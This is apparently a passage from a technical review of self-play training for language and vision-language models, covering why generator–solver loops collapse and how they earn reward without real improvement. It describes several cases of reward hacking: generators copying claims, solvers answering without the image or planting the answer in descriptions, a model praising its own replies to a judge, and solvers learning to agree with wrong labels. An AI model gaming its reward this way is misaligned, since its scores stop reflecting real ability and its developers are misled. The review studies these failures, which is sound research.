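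Fan and colleagues looked for this effect by reproducing R-Zero and testing solvers from different rounds on questions from different rounds. If training were stable, questions from later rounds should be harder for any given solver. But the third generator's questions were harder, the fourth's were easier for every solver, and the fifth's were harder again. This fits their theory, but a single reproduction cannot rule out ordinary variation between rounds.

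DARC's remedy is to train the generator and the solver in separate stages. The generator receives a document and a target success rate of 80%, 50% or 20%, then writes a question based on the document. Its reward rises as a fixed solver's success rate gets closer to the target. Because this solver never changes, the generator's goal stays the same throughout its training. The generator loses reward if a judge model finds that the question does not fit the document.

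The trained generator then writes up to 60,000 questions, and the solver practices on them from easy to hard. The solver first answers each question eight times with the document in view, and its most common answer becomes the pseudo-label. The solver then has to reach that answer without the document.

The table gives average scores on nine benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning. The last column shows General-Reasoner, which was trained on about 230,000 human-annotated examples.

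| Model | Before training | R-Zero | SPICE | DARC | Human-annotated data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 41.9 | 48.2 | 50.2 | 52.2 | 54.3 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 49.9 | 53.7 | 53.9 | 56.3 | 56.0 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 24.6 | 35.2 | 38.4 | 40.6 | – |

DARC scores 2.6 to 5.4 points higher than R-Zero, but it also uses documents, which R-Zero does not. Training the 4-billion-parameter model just to predict the text of those documents raised its mathematics average from 53.1 to 62.9, compared with 66.7 for DARC. SPICE is a fairer comparison because it also generates questions from documents, and Fan and colleagues ran it with the same prompts and documents. DARC scores 2.0 to 2.4 points higher than SPICE, a lead that reflects its different way of making labels as well as the separation of the two stages.

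Other tests suggest that training the generator adds little. When an untrained Qwen3-4B wrote the questions, the mathematics average was still 65.5. Replacing the document-based labels with an ordinary majority vote lowered the average to 65.0. The documents improved the labels less than one might expect. When the 4-billion-parameter model's answers with and without the document differed, the document helped only 50.9% of the time, and long documents usually made the answers worse.

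The results do show that a generator can be useful without adapting to the solver. Questions from the 4-billion-parameter model's generator raised the 8-billion-parameter model to 70.9 in mathematics, almost the same as the 71.1 it reached with its own generator's questions. Extending this to images is an inference. A VLM version would need an equivalent of the document, such as the data behind a chart, that the solver could see when making labels but not when practicing.

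*INFUSER* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), also a study in text, found that a generator that keeps adapting can beat a frozen one. Its generator earns reward for questions that would move the solver's weights in a direction that improves its answers to a small set of real questions with known answers. An 8-billion-parameter generator trained this way produced better solvers in mathematics and coding than a frozen 32-billion-parameter generator. Together with DARC, this suggests that coupling the two models is not harmful in itself, and that the generator's reward matters more. But INFUSER needs some verified answers, so it gives up part of the independence from human labels that makes self-play attractive.

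### Does the loop produce anything new to learn?

Even a stable loop could stop improving because the generator produces nothing more that the model can learn. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* that this is the main reason self-play stalls. In their view, a loop keeps improving a model only if each round produces more learnable information, meaning patterns the model can absorb and reuse.

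Their definition starts from data compression. A set of training data can be described in two parts, a model that captures its patterns and the details that the model fails to predict. Learnable information, which they call epiplexity, is the length of the model that makes the total description shortest, among all models within a given limit on size and computation. The details that this model fails to predict count as noise. A thousand copies of one question contain little learnable information because a very short model describes them. Random digits also contain little because no model can predict them. Useful training data lies between these extremes, at a point that depends on the learner.

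Liu and colleagues estimate the quantity by adding up how much better the model predicts each token after training than when the token first appears in training. If each of 1,000 tokens has a loss of 3 bits at first and 1 bit after training, the estimate is 2,000 bits.

They propose three conditions for lasting improvement. Setting and checking tasks must be easier than solving them, and the generator and checker must improve along with the solver. The model's size or its computation per answer must grow, so that it can absorb more complex patterns. And the loop must seek out new information from outside.

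Liu and colleagues' evidence comes from two small experiments with Absolute Zero's programming tasks. In one, stronger generators produced data with more learnable information, and writing a program from examples yielded much more of it than predicting an output or finding an input. As the solver got larger, the estimated amount rose and then fell, which they attribute to larger models memorizing the data. In the other, they measured the learnable information over successive rounds of self-play. It fluctuated sharply instead of rising, while the solver got worse and the generator's problems became less varied.

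This supports the view that ordinary self-play does not reliably produce more to learn. It does not show that a shortage of learnable information caused the decline, since poor rewards or wrong labels could cause both the shortage and the decline. Liu and colleagues did not build a system that meets their three conditions and show that it keeps improving. They acknowledge that the measure is new and that some learnable information may be useless for the task.

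Learnable information can also be false. If a generator labels every picture of a crowd with one person too few, a solver can learn this consistent error, and the estimate would count it as a gain. The measure therefore cannot replace checking whether the labels are true.

For image systems, new pictures could supply the outside information that the argument requires, though this is an inference. DUEL offers little support for it so far, since a larger image collection barely improved its results.

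## Why do training runs collapse?

DUEL breaks down in long runs, even though Qiu and colleagues offer an equilibrium proof as a sign of its stability. They report in an appendix that after about 3,000 training steps the solver answers "no" more and more often, until its reward on true claims falls to zero.

### The drift towards "no" in DUEL

The appendix implies that the reward for a correct verdict increases with the probability the solver gave it, which is the opposite of the printed formula. Suppose, for simplicity, that the reward equals that probability for a correct verdict and zero for a wrong one. A solver that accepts half of all true claims then averages 0.25 on them, because it is right half the time and gets a reward of 0.5 each time it is right. If it accepts only 10%, the average is 0.01. A solver that rejects 90% of false claims averages 0.81 on them.

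From there the solver has little chance of recovering. At an acceptance rate of 10%, three replies to a true claim include a "yes" only 27% of the time, and at 1%, only 3% of the time. Even a correct "yes" may earn too little to be reinforced, because DUEL adds the scores for the true and the false claim before it compares pairs of replies. For example, one pair might get both claims right and earn 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7, while another wrongly rejects the true claim but rejects the false one with more confidence and earns 0.8. The second pair gets the higher advantage, so the update makes "no" even more likely.

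Qiu and colleagues add a reward floor, a minimum reward for any correct verdict. With a floor of 0.4, the first pair in the example earns 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0 and comes out ahead. The floor has to be in place before the drift has gone far, because it can't reward a "yes" that no reply contains. In the run Qiu and colleagues plot, a floor of 0.4 kept the rewards on true and false claims at about 0.25 to 0.30 through all 5,000 steps.

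They also compared four settings in shorter runs of 1,000 steps, averaging over the last 100:

| Floor | Reward on true claims | Reward on false claims | Steps on which true claims earned more |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.313 | 0.582 | 29% |
| 0.2 | 0.296 | 0.659 | 19% |
| 0.4 | 0.395 | 0.588 | 34% |
| 0.6 | 0.394 | 0.585 | 28% |

This comparison is weak evidence about which floor prevents collapse, because the runs ended about 2,000 steps before the collapse begins. The differences are also small. The last column counts steps out of 100, and two other runs that appear to share the best settings scored 30% and 29%. If the reward on false claims comes from rejecting them correctly, the solver already favoured answering "no" by step 1,000, regardless of the floor.

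DUEL's main benchmark results come from 5,000-step runs without the floor. Qiu and colleagues write that training stopped "before full collapse affected downstream performance", but they also report that the trouble starts at about step 3,000, so about two-fifths of that training came after it. The appendix is hard to reconcile with their statements elsewhere in the paper that training "remains stable across iterations", that accuracy on true and false claims is roughly balanced, and that the reward brings improvement "with no plateau or collapse".

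The choice of metrics may be part of the explanation. The solver's win rate settles at about 65% by step 2,000, but this figure averages over true and false claims. A solver that accepts 40% of true claims and rejects 90% of false ones also scores 65%, and one that always answers "no" scores 50%. Most benchmark questions ask for numbers or multiple-choice answers, so a bias towards "no" might not lower the benchmark scores either. The benchmark gains are evidence that the trained model was still useful, but they don't show whether the game was stable.

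### When agreement replaces accuracy

Half of DUEL's labels are "yes", which at least works against the drift. When the labels come from the solver's own votes, nothing in the reward works against it.

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a text model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and used fixed sets of mathematics problems instead of a generator. The model answered each problem 32 times and earned a reward for every answer that matched the most common one. On two of the three problem sets, this worked about as well as training with the correct answers.

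The third set was the 17,398 harder problems used in DAPO. Accuracy on separate test problems rose just as fast at first, peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps, and then fell steeply, while training with correct answers kept improving. The reward jumped when accuracy fell. The model had begun to write nearly random tokens followed by the same answer to almost every problem, so every rollout agreed with the majority and earned full reward.

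*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives another example, from a 3-billion-parameter model trained on science questions with rewards based on majority vote. On a problem about preparing a sugar solution, the model correctly calculated that the solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. On another problem, it derived the right formula for a wheel's top speed and again answered 0. All the rollouts agreed on 0, so the reward was 1.

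*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single question, rewarding agreement with the model's most probable answer drives that answer's probability to 1, whether or not it is right. Shafayat and colleagues saw a model converge on the same answer to nearly all questions. They suspect this happens because, with a steady supply of new problems, repeating one answer is the simplest way to earn reward on all of them. When they trained on only 30 problems, the model settled on a separate answer for each. Its rollouts then stopped differing, so training stopped changing the model, and accuracy stayed high.

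Several methods prevented the collapse. Stopping early worked, and correct answers for 1% of the problems were enough to decide when to stop. Training on labels that the original model had produced beforehand kept the run stable at about the same accuracy. Training on the easiest third of the problems also worked, even when the only measure of difficulty was how often the model's answers agreed. This last result suggests a problem for adversarial self-play, where many generators earn the most reward for questions on which the solver's answers disagree.

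Not every run collapses. The conditions under which training without labels works are unsettled, according to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), which aims to explain when self-generated rewards can replace verified ones.

### What a data gate prevents

*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) added the generator back and tested whether stability depends more on the rewards or on which tasks enter training. Its setup followed Absolute Zero. One 4-billion-parameter text model wrote Python programs as the generator and predicted their output as the solver. A data gate admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice. With the gate off, any response in the right format could enter the training pool.

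The solver received either a grounded reward, for matching Python's output, or a self-consistency reward, equal to the share of its 16 rollouts that gave the same answer. The generator's reward rose as the solver failed more often. Failure meant disagreeing with Python's output if the generator was grounded, or with the output the generator had claimed if it was ungrounded. Pu and colleagues ran seven of the eight possible combinations, and repeated them in a toy programming language.

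| Data gate | Solver's reward | Generator's reward | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, toy language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| On | Grounded | Grounded | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Self-consistency | Grounded | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Self-consistency | Ungrounded | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Grounded | Grounded | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Grounded | Ungrounded | 0.006 | 0.58 |
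| Off | Self-consistency | Grounded | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Self-consistency | Ungrounded | 0.007 | 0.18 |

In Python, the model learned in every run with the gate, but every run without it ended with a score far below the untrained model's. Separate tests of finding inputs and writing code showed the same split. With the gate on, removing the grounded reward lowered the solver's score by only about 4 points.

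The ungated runs failed in different ways depending on the reward. With a self-consistency reward, the solver's rollouts came to agree almost perfectly on wrong answers within about 200 steps, much as in Shafayat and colleagues' experiment. With a grounded reward, the generator filled the pool with programs whose output depended on things like random hashing or how Python displays decimals. If a program prints a different result each time, its recorded output is partly luck, and even an accurate check against it teaches the solver nothing.

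The toy language separates these two failures. It has 15 operators, such as addition and maximum, and two integer variables. Every valid program produces exactly one integer, so no program is ambiguous. Solvers with a grounded reward stayed near their starting level without a gate. Solvers with a self-consistency reward still got worse, so false consensus can occur without ambiguous tasks. The test had 150 problems, so each score has a standard error of about 4 points. The gated runs' modest gains could be chance, but the falls to 0.38 and 0.18 are too large for that.

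Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict gate is enough to keep training stable and that no reward is enough without one. The second claim holds only in Python, since a grounded reward prevented collapse in the toy language, though they argue that the toy interpreter serves as a gate. The first claim also needs qualifying, because the gate relies on Python. A self-consistency solver behind this gate has no access to correct answers, but it trains only on tasks known to have a correct answer.

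### Why a grounded generator might make things worse

Among the ungated Python runs with a self-consistency solver, the one with the grounded generator collapsed sooner. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. In their explanation, a generator whose reward depends on Python's real output writes cleaner, better-structured programs. Rollouts agree more easily on these programs, and because the solver is rewarded only for agreement, they converge on shared errors sooner.

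There are reasons to doubt this. With the gate in place, the solver trains almost entirely on clean programs and does not collapse. Pu and colleagues argue in their introduction that agreement is easiest on ambiguous tasks, which would imply the reverse. In the toy language, the run with the grounded generator ended at 0.38, against 0.18 for the other run. The faster collapse has so far been observed in only one pair of runs. Still, it suggests that a better reward for the generator may not protect a solver that grades itself.

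### How much leakage a run can survive

Pu and colleagues tested how strict the gate must be by letting through a random share of the programs that failed the check, at seven levels from 0 to 100%. They used the ungrounded generator and the self-consistency solver.

At 5% leakage, the gap between the solver's reward and its real accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on test programs of the same kind hardly changed, from 0.674 to 0.668. Test accuracy was still 0.651 at 20% leakage but fell to 0.004 at 40%.

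This was not visible in an average over a wider mix of tests. With a strict gate, the average ended at 0.619. With 40% leakage, it ended at 0.329, still slightly above that run's starting score of 0.313. It ended below its starting score only with 70% leakage, falling from 0.316 to 0.305. A team that watched only this average might have concluded that training with 40% leakage was merely ineffective, when the model had lost the skill it was meant to learn.

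The leakage figures are shares of the programs that fail the check, not of the training pool. If half of the generator's programs fail, 5% leakage makes about 5% of the admitted programs bad. If nine in ten fail, the same leakage makes 31% of them bad. The pool therefore becomes contaminated faster as the generator gets worse, which may be why accuracy falls so abruptly between 20% and 40% leakage.

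Loosening the gate later did not help. Pu and colleagues trained with a strict gate for 150 steps, then switched to 5% leakage. The run performed about as well as the strict one until step 400, then fell to 0.420 at step 450, compared with 0.674 for the strict run. This is puzzling because 5% leakage from the first step had done almost no harm. Ordinary variation between runs could account for some of the drop.

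Improvement under a strict gate also levels off. The solver in the fully grounded run learned quickly for 160 steps, more slowly until about step 440 as it reused stored programs, and then stopped improving. In the leakage tests, the strict gate was letting fewer than 1% of the generator's outputs into the pool late in training. It still gave the best scores on both tests, though Pu and colleagues had considered whether some leakage might help by widening the supply of tasks. They suggest adding tasks from outside instead.

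### A collapse with images

Applying these results to VLMs is an inference. A question about a photograph can't be run twice to check that it has a single answer. The closest direct test is *RISE*, in which one VLM plays both roles and majority votes supply the labels.

*RISE*, from Alibaba, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with and without a "quality supervisor", which is the current solver prompted to judge whether a question is valid and whether the majority answer to it is acceptable. These judgments feed into the generator's reward and also decide which questions the solver trains on. *RISE* also varied how long it trained one role before switching to the other. The table gives the average score on seven benchmarks, where the model scored 48.17 before this training.

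| Version | 20 steps | 40 steps | 60 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No supervisor, switching every 20 steps | 49.58 | 50.32 | 49.96 |
| No supervisor, switching every 5 steps | 50.43 | 50.42 | 44.85 |
| Supervisor, switching every 5 steps | 50.64 | 51.65 | 51.71 |
| The same, with balanced question types | 51.20 | 51.74 | 52.26 |

The second run ended with scores well below the untrained model's. Between steps 40 and 60, its score on MMMU's college-level questions fell from 52.5 to 41.2 and its MathVerse score fell from 42.4 to 33.8, while its ChartQA score fell by less than 2 points. Without a supervisor, the share of generated questions that were both valid and correctly labeled fell below 10%.

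Switching roles more often helped at first but later hurt. A generator that gets quick feedback from the solver can find useful questions sooner, but it can also find faulty ones that earn high rewards. This is consistent with the concern behind DARC that tightly coupled models destabilize each other, except that with a supervisor, frequent switching worked better than infrequent switching. Because the supervisor changes both the reward and the choice of training questions, we can't tell from this experiment which matters more, a question Pu and colleagues tried to answer for text.

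### When the generator repeats itself

A generator's questions can be valid but too similar. In *RISE*, the generator drifted towards mathematics and counting questions, which most easily earned the reward for difficulty. To counter this, *RISE* tracks six types of question and adds a bonus to the generator's reward for the less frequent ones. For example, if the average type has appeared 100 times recently but a type such as spatial or logical questions has appeared only 40 times, that type receives a bonus of 0.6, which has a weight of 0.2 in the reward. The training set also contains about equal numbers of each type.

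Based on the table, this narrowing seems to have been the smaller problem. Balancing the types added 0.55 points at step 60, whereas adding the supervisor to the fast version made a difference of 6.9 points.

*Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same problem over five rounds of R-Zero, the text system for mathematics. Nearly all the loss of variety came between the first and second rounds. The paper's "mean difficulty", which seems to measure how often the solver's answers agree, rose from 0.50 to 0.86 with 4-billion-parameter models and from 0.71 to 0.92 with 8-billion-parameter ones. R-Zero's data gate rejects questions above 0.7, so the typical question had become too easy to be accepted.

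The generator was rephrasing a small stock of problems, but measures of wording did not detect the change. The overlap in word sequences between questions, which R-Zero's repetition penalty measures, stayed level throughout. Measures based on meaning, such as the effective number of distinct question types, stopped changing after the second round.

Vocabulary dropout blocks a random 15% or 25% of the generator's tokens, except those needed for formatting, and picks a new set for every batch. If the generator keeps producing problems about trains, blocking "train" forces it to use another subject or another word. It can't rely on a fixed substitute, because the next batch may block that too.

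With 25% of the tokens blocked, the 8-billion-parameter solver averaged 43.8 on six mathematics benchmarks after five rounds, compared with 39.4 for ordinary R-Zero and 38.9 for the untrained model. The share of questions in the useful range of difficulty rose from 6.4% to 17.6%. However, more than four-fifths of the 4.4-point gain over ordinary R-Zero comes from three small sets of competition problems, where a few extra correct answers raise the score considerably. The smaller model gained 1 point with 15% of the tokens blocked and lost 1.8 points with 25% blocked.

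A second test also suggests that the questions themselves were better. Dineen and colleagues used an outside model, GPT-5-mini, to check the answers to questions from the last round. They then trained a fresh 4-billion-parameter model on only the questions whose answers it confirmed. The model averaged 41.3 when trained on the questions from vocabulary dropout and 38.2 when trained on those from ordinary R-Zero.

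Making the questions more varied did not fix the wrong labels. By the last round, only about 32% to 39% of the generator's own answers were correct, with or without dropout. Dropout also lowered the solver's average by 1.4 points when the generator was larger than the solver. Nobody has reported testing it on an image loop, where changing the picture already makes the questions somewhat more varied.

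*Self-Evolving Visual Questioner* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains a VLM to write questions about images, without using a contest. The VLM responds to several prompts that ask for questions about, for example, comparisons, spatial relations or the interpretation of a scene. A frozen copy of the original model rewrites each question to require more looking or more reasoning. A filter then drops any rewrite that is ambiguous, can't be answered from the image, or is no harder than the first version. Ordinary supervised training on 10,000 of the remaining questions and answers produces the next questioner.

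The frozen copy matters because its output does not become less varied as the questioner trains. Liang and colleagues measured variety as the average difference in meaning among five questions about the same picture. Qwen2.5-VL-3B started at 0.28. Training on the model's raw questions lowered the score to 0.26, adding the rewriting step raised it to 0.32, and adding the filter raised it to 0.35. A second round raised it to 0.37, and the scores of two other models also rose in both rounds.

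A model could score well on this measure by asking the same five varied questions about every picture. Better questions also did little to improve the models' answers. After two rounds, average accuracy on the answering benchmarks rose 2.1 points for the smallest model, rose 1.0 for another and fell 0.2 for the third. Two rounds may be too few to tell whether the variety lasts.

### Telling the causes apart

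The mildest cause is vanishing advantages, which occur when rewards within a group are equal. They can stall a run but can't by themselves make the model worse. Shen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *EvolvedGRPO*, saw such a stall with images when they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO for three rounds on the same labeled mathematics problems. The model's average score on five benchmarks rose from 57.6 to 59.4 after the first round, then only to 59.7 and 60.1 after the next two. They attribute the slowdown to the model memorizing the problems, which makes its rewards converge.

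The remedy is a generator that edits the picture and adds steps to the question. In one example, the original answer is an area of 6. The new question asks the solver to find the difference between that answer and 5, which is 1, and then calculate 3 × 1/4 + 9/4, which is 3. With an adversarially trained generator, the average reached 62.1 in the third round. Adding steps without training the generator gave about 61.3, so around half of the improvement over plain GRPO did not depend on adversarial training.

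Vanishing advantages are more serious when they follow another failure. Once all the rollouts agree on a wrong answer, a self-consistency reward scores them equally, so the advantages vanish and training has no signal to correct the mistake.

The causes leave different traces, and the evidence for them with images is uneven:

| Cause | What to look for | Evidence with images |
|---|---|---|
| Vanishing advantages | Equal rewards within groups, and scores that level off | Shen and colleagues report a stall |
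| One-sided answers | Accuracy that differs sharply between "yes" and "no" cases | Qiu and colleagues report a collapse of the training reward |
| False consensus | Rising agreement with falling accuracy on labeled questions | Wrong majority labels are common, but the full collapse comes from text |
| Bad tasks | A falling share of questions with one correct answer | *RISE* ends below the untrained model |
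| Narrow tasks | Question types that concentrate, even if the wording varies | *RISE* drifts to mathematics and counting, and MM-Zero to histograms |

These causes can reinforce one another. In *RISE*, the faulty questions also had unreliable majority labels, so bad tasks and false consensus probably both contributed to the fall.

False consensus is the least certain of the five for VLMs. The conditions for it exist, since majority labels are often wrong, as Heakl and colleagues found, and those in VisPlay became less accurate from round to round. Yet He and colleagues found that VisPlay's solvers kept improving on the questions from its first round. The image runs may have stopped too early for this collapse to appear. VisPlay's larger solvers trained for only 30 steps in total, while Shafayat and colleagues' text model peaked after 400 or more, although steps differ in size between systems.

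## How can the models earn reward without seeing better?

A model can hack its reward without the run collapsing. *Decouple to Generalize* describes how VLMs that train on synthetic data or on their own judgments can find patterns that earn a high reward and keep exploiting them, which makes training unstable. The paper treats this as a problem with the whole approach, but the details depend on each system's reward formulas. In DUEL's game as published, for example, the generator has a very easy way to win.

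### Writing the same claim twice

Suppose the generator writes "The red bar is taller than the blue bar" as the true claim and repeats it word for word as the false one. The solver judges the claims separately, so it receives the same input twice, but the correct label is "yes" once and "no" once. Any reply that scores +0.2 under one label scores −0.2 under the other, so every solver, good or bad, averages zero on such a pair. The generator still earns the full similarity bonus of 0.2.

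The table compares this pair with others. The red bar is taller, and the solver reads the chart correctly and confidently, with the same surprisal of 0.2 as in the earlier examples.

| Written as the true claim | Written as the false claim | Solver's total | Generator's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "taller" | "shorter" | 0.4 | −0.29 |
| "taller" | "higher" | 0 | 0.11 |
| "taller" | "taller" | 0 | 0.20 |
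| "shorter" | "taller" | −0.4 | 0.51 |

The only valid pair, "taller" and "shorter", earns the generator its lowest reward. That reward is negative, so the update makes such pairs less probable, while the invalid pairs have positive rewards and become more probable.

The generator earns the most reward by presenting a false claim as true and a true one as false, but only while the solver keeps reading the chart correctly. The solver could learn to reverse its answers, which would turn the generator's gain into a loss. It has no such defense when the two claims are copies, because nothing in its input distinguishes them.

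In theory, the game as printed also leads to copying. If a solver gives the same mix of replies to every claim, without reading the claim or looking at the image, its total averages zero on any pair. The generator can then gain only from the similarity bonus, which is largest for a copy. Every solver averages zero against a generator that copies, so this solver can't do better by changing. The two strategies therefore form a Nash equilibrium.

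The generator also copies in every other equilibrium, provided the networks can represent these two strategies. All equilibria of a zero-sum game have the same value, which here is 0.2 for the generator, and the generator's equilibrium strategies must earn at least this value against any solver. Against the solver that ignores the claims, only copying earns 0.2. The accurate solver in the table is not part of any equilibrium, because the generator could earn 0.51 against it by swapping the labels. The solver therefore has nothing to learn in the equilibrium that Qiu and colleagues offer as a sign of stability.

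The printed formula treats confidence oddly, but the copy would earn more than the valid pair even without that oddity. If a correct reply earned 0.82 and a wrong one earned nothing, as the paper's appendix suggests, the generator's reward would be −1.52 for the valid pair and −0.62 for the copy.

All of this follows from the formulas, but nobody has reported seeing it in a training run. The prompt asks the generator for a false claim, and a capable VLM will usually try to write one. DUEL's benchmark gains, which depended on the pairing of claims, also suggest that many pairs were valid. But Qiu and colleagues report no audit of whether the claims were true or false as labeled. The solver's win rate of about 65% doesn't show that most pairs were valid either. A solver that judged every valid pair correctly and got half the verdicts right on copies would reach that rate even if 70% of the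 pairs were copies.

The paper comes closest to this problem in its tests of the similarity bonus. Qiu and colleagues write that with a weight of 0.6 or more, the claims become so similar that the rewards on true and false claims converge. These rewards were 0.261 and 0.273 at a weight of 0.6, compared with 0.391 and 0.479 at the usual 0.2. But they were also close at a weight of 0.1 (0.258 and 0.237), so similarity may not be the reason. Another appendix gives the opposite explanation, that a high weight makes the false claims trivially easy to recognize. Reading a sample of the claims would show which explanation is right.

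### Answering without the image

The solver can also earn reward without using the image. Most stop signs are red, so "red" is usually the right answer to a question about a stop sign's color. If some rollouts guess "red" and others misread the image and answer incorrectly, GRPO reinforces the guess, along with any invented description that came before it.

The generator can also leave clues in its wording. If its false claims tended to contain exact numbers and its true claims did not, the solver could learn to reject claims with exact numbers. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes a similar shortcut in medicine, where a classifier learns to recognize the hospital that took an X-ray instead of features of the disease.

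A cruder shortcut is to favor one answer, as in DUEL's drift towards "no". Half of DUEL's labels are "yes", but systems whose generators write their own yes-or-no questions may lack this balance. If 70% of the pseudo-labels are "yes", a solver can match 70% of them by always answering "yes".

### Making the model answer from its own description

In *Vision-SR1*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent language shortcuts by testing whether the model's description of an image contains enough information to answer the question. They trained one VLM on about 47,000 questions with known answers, drawn from 24 datasets, rather than using self-play.

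The model answers each question in two passes. In the first, it receives the image and writes a description, its reasoning and an answer, and it earns a reward if the answer is correct. In the second, it receives only the question and its own description, and it earns a separate visual reward if it still answers correctly. For the earlier question about the median of Japan's line on a chart, a description that lists Japan's values for 2013, 2014 and 2015 would earn the visual reward, but "a line chart of several countries" would not.

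Vision-SR1 calculates advantages for the two passes separately and weights them equally. Its printed equations leave it unclear whether the visual reward trains the description at all. They apply that reward to the tokens the model writes in the second pass, when the description is part of the input. Taken literally, the equations would train the model to reason from descriptions, not to write better ones.

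As a control, Li and colleagues trained the same models on the same data but rewarded only the final answer. The table gives averages over seven benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Answer reward only | Vision-SR1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 35.5 | 47.1 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.5 | 50.7 | 52.2 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 44.4 | 46.0 | 49.5 |

For the Qwen models, the answer reward alone accounts for more than 85% of the gain. The visual reward matters more for MiMo-VL-7B, where it adds 3.5 of the 5.1 points. The second pass lengthened a 20-step run of a 7-billion-parameter model from about 10.5 to 13 hours.

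Higher scores don't show that the model relies more on the image. ViLP tests this more directly. Its questions have a likely answer based on the text alone, which the image can contradict. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 45.1 before training, 51.3 with the answer reward and 52.6 with Vision-SR1. For MiMo-VL-7B, the scores were 56.4, 58.2 and 59.3. Although ViLP is the test closest to the visual reward's purpose, that reward adds only about a point.

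Li and colleagues also measured a "language shortcut rate", the share of all questions that the model answers correctly after writing an inadequate description. A description counts as inadequate if Gemini 2.5 Flash can't answer the question correctly from it. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the paper reports an average rate of 9.8% with the visual reward and 10.1% without it, but averaging the seven benchmark scores gives 8.7% for both. With the visual reward, the rate was lower on three benchmarks, higher on three and the same on one. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the recalculated average fell from 9.1% to 8.4%.

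For the larger model, there is no sign that the visual reward reduced shortcuts overall. About one in six of its correct answers still came after an inadequate description of the image. Some of these may not be shortcuts, since the model can use a detail without mentioning it.

After training, the model's attention to the image also increased in its early and late layers and decreased in some middle layers. This comparison was with the model before training, so the answer reward alone might have caused the same changes.

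The model can hack the visual reward itself. If it can guess the answer from the question, it passes the second test even with an empty description. It can also write the answer into the description. *Seeing with You* (2026), which trains a model to describe images for a solver, calls this "answer shortcutting". Its method uses a language model to check each description for the answer and gives no reward if the answer is there. Li and colleagues mention no such check, so Vision-SR1 is probably open to this shortcut. The check would be hard to apply to a counting question, where "seven bottles" is both the visual evidence and the answer.

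The same model writes and reads the description, so it could also develop wording that only it can interpret, like the private vocabulary Konyushkova and colleagues warned about. *CapRL* (2025) has a separate text-only model answer multiple-choice questions from each caption, which should make this harder. *CapRL* adopted this test because captioning models had learned to exploit earlier reward models by writing too much or too little.

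VLMs do find such exploits in practice. In early runs of *Vero* (2026), which used a judge model to score a VLM's replies, the VLM began to praise its own replies. It wrote that one reply "exhaustively documents every distinguishable visual element". *Vero* added a penalty for this kind of commentary.

### When both models learn the same mistake

Vision-SR1 depends on known answers. With pseudo-labels instead, its second pass could reward a description that contains the same mistake as the label.

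Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *False Frontiers*, measured how such shared mistakes build up during self-play. They studied text-only search agents, which search documents before answering, so applying their results to images is an inference.

Researchers reran an existing system called Dr. Zero. Its generator reads a source document and writes a question and an answer, and the answer becomes the pseudo-label. The solver makes five attempts to find the answer by searching. The generator earns a reward of 1 if exactly one of the five answers matches the pseudo-label, 0.75 if two match, 0.5 if three match and 0.25 if four match. It earns nothing if all or none match.

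Suppose a document states that work on a bridge began in 1925 and that the bridge opened in 1932. The generator asks when the bridge opened and labels 1925 as the correct answer. A solver that always finds the right year never matches this label, so the generator earns nothing. But if the question enters the training set, the solver learns to answer 1925. If the generator later repeats the mistake in another question about the bridge, it earns the maximum reward when just one of the solver's five answers is 1925.

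Chen and colleagues call this growth of shared errors "co-cheating", though they don't suggest that the models coordinate on purpose. To measure it, they saved the document, the pseudo-label and the five answers at each step, and had GPT-6 Astra judge them after training had ended. GPT-6 Astra worked out a reference answer from the document, and left about 14% of the cases undecided for lack of evidence. Chen and colleagues considered it impractical for people to check every step, so the figures depend on GPT-6 Astra's accuracy.

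In the first round, false agreement made up 0.4% of the 4-billion-parameter model's answers and 0.3% of the 9-billion-parameter model's. By the third round, it had risen to 6.1% and 8.8%, while the reward inside the loop improved. The table shows the third round in detail.

| Third round of Dr. Zero | 4 billion parameters | 9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labels that are correct | 74.7% | 73.7% |
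| Answers that match the pseudo-label | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| False agreement | 6.1% | 8.8% |
| Correct answers that a wrong label marks as errors | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| Answers that are correct | 66.9% | 68.9% |

The solver's accuracy is the percentage of its answers that match the label, minus the matches where the label is wrong, plus the correct answers that a wrong label rejected. For the smaller model, that is 71.0 − 6.1 + 2.0 = 66.9%. The loop can measure only the match rate, which overestimates accuracy by about 4 points for the smaller model and about 6 for the larger one.

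Harder questions can't fully explain the rise in false agreement. They would make the solver answer wrongly more often, but they wouldn't make it repeat the generator's particular mistake more often. The share of correct answers marked wrong because of bad labels also fell at the same time, which suggests that the solver was learning to agree with wrong labels.

### Why repeated verification helped little

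Chen and colleagues first tried checking each question before training. The same model answered it three times with the source document and three times without it. If at least two answers in each set agreed and the two majority answers matched, that answer replaced the generator's label. Otherwise, they discarded the question.

This lowered false agreement only from 6.1% to 5.7% in the smaller model and from 8.8% to 7.2% in the larger one, but used about 90% more compute. Repeated sampling removes occasional mistakes but not consistent ones. If the model gives the same wrong answer 80% of the time, with or without the document, the check approves it in about 80% of cases.

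If a wrong label gets past the check, the solver trains on it and can later reward the generator for repeating the error.

### Scoring by a solver that never trained on the source

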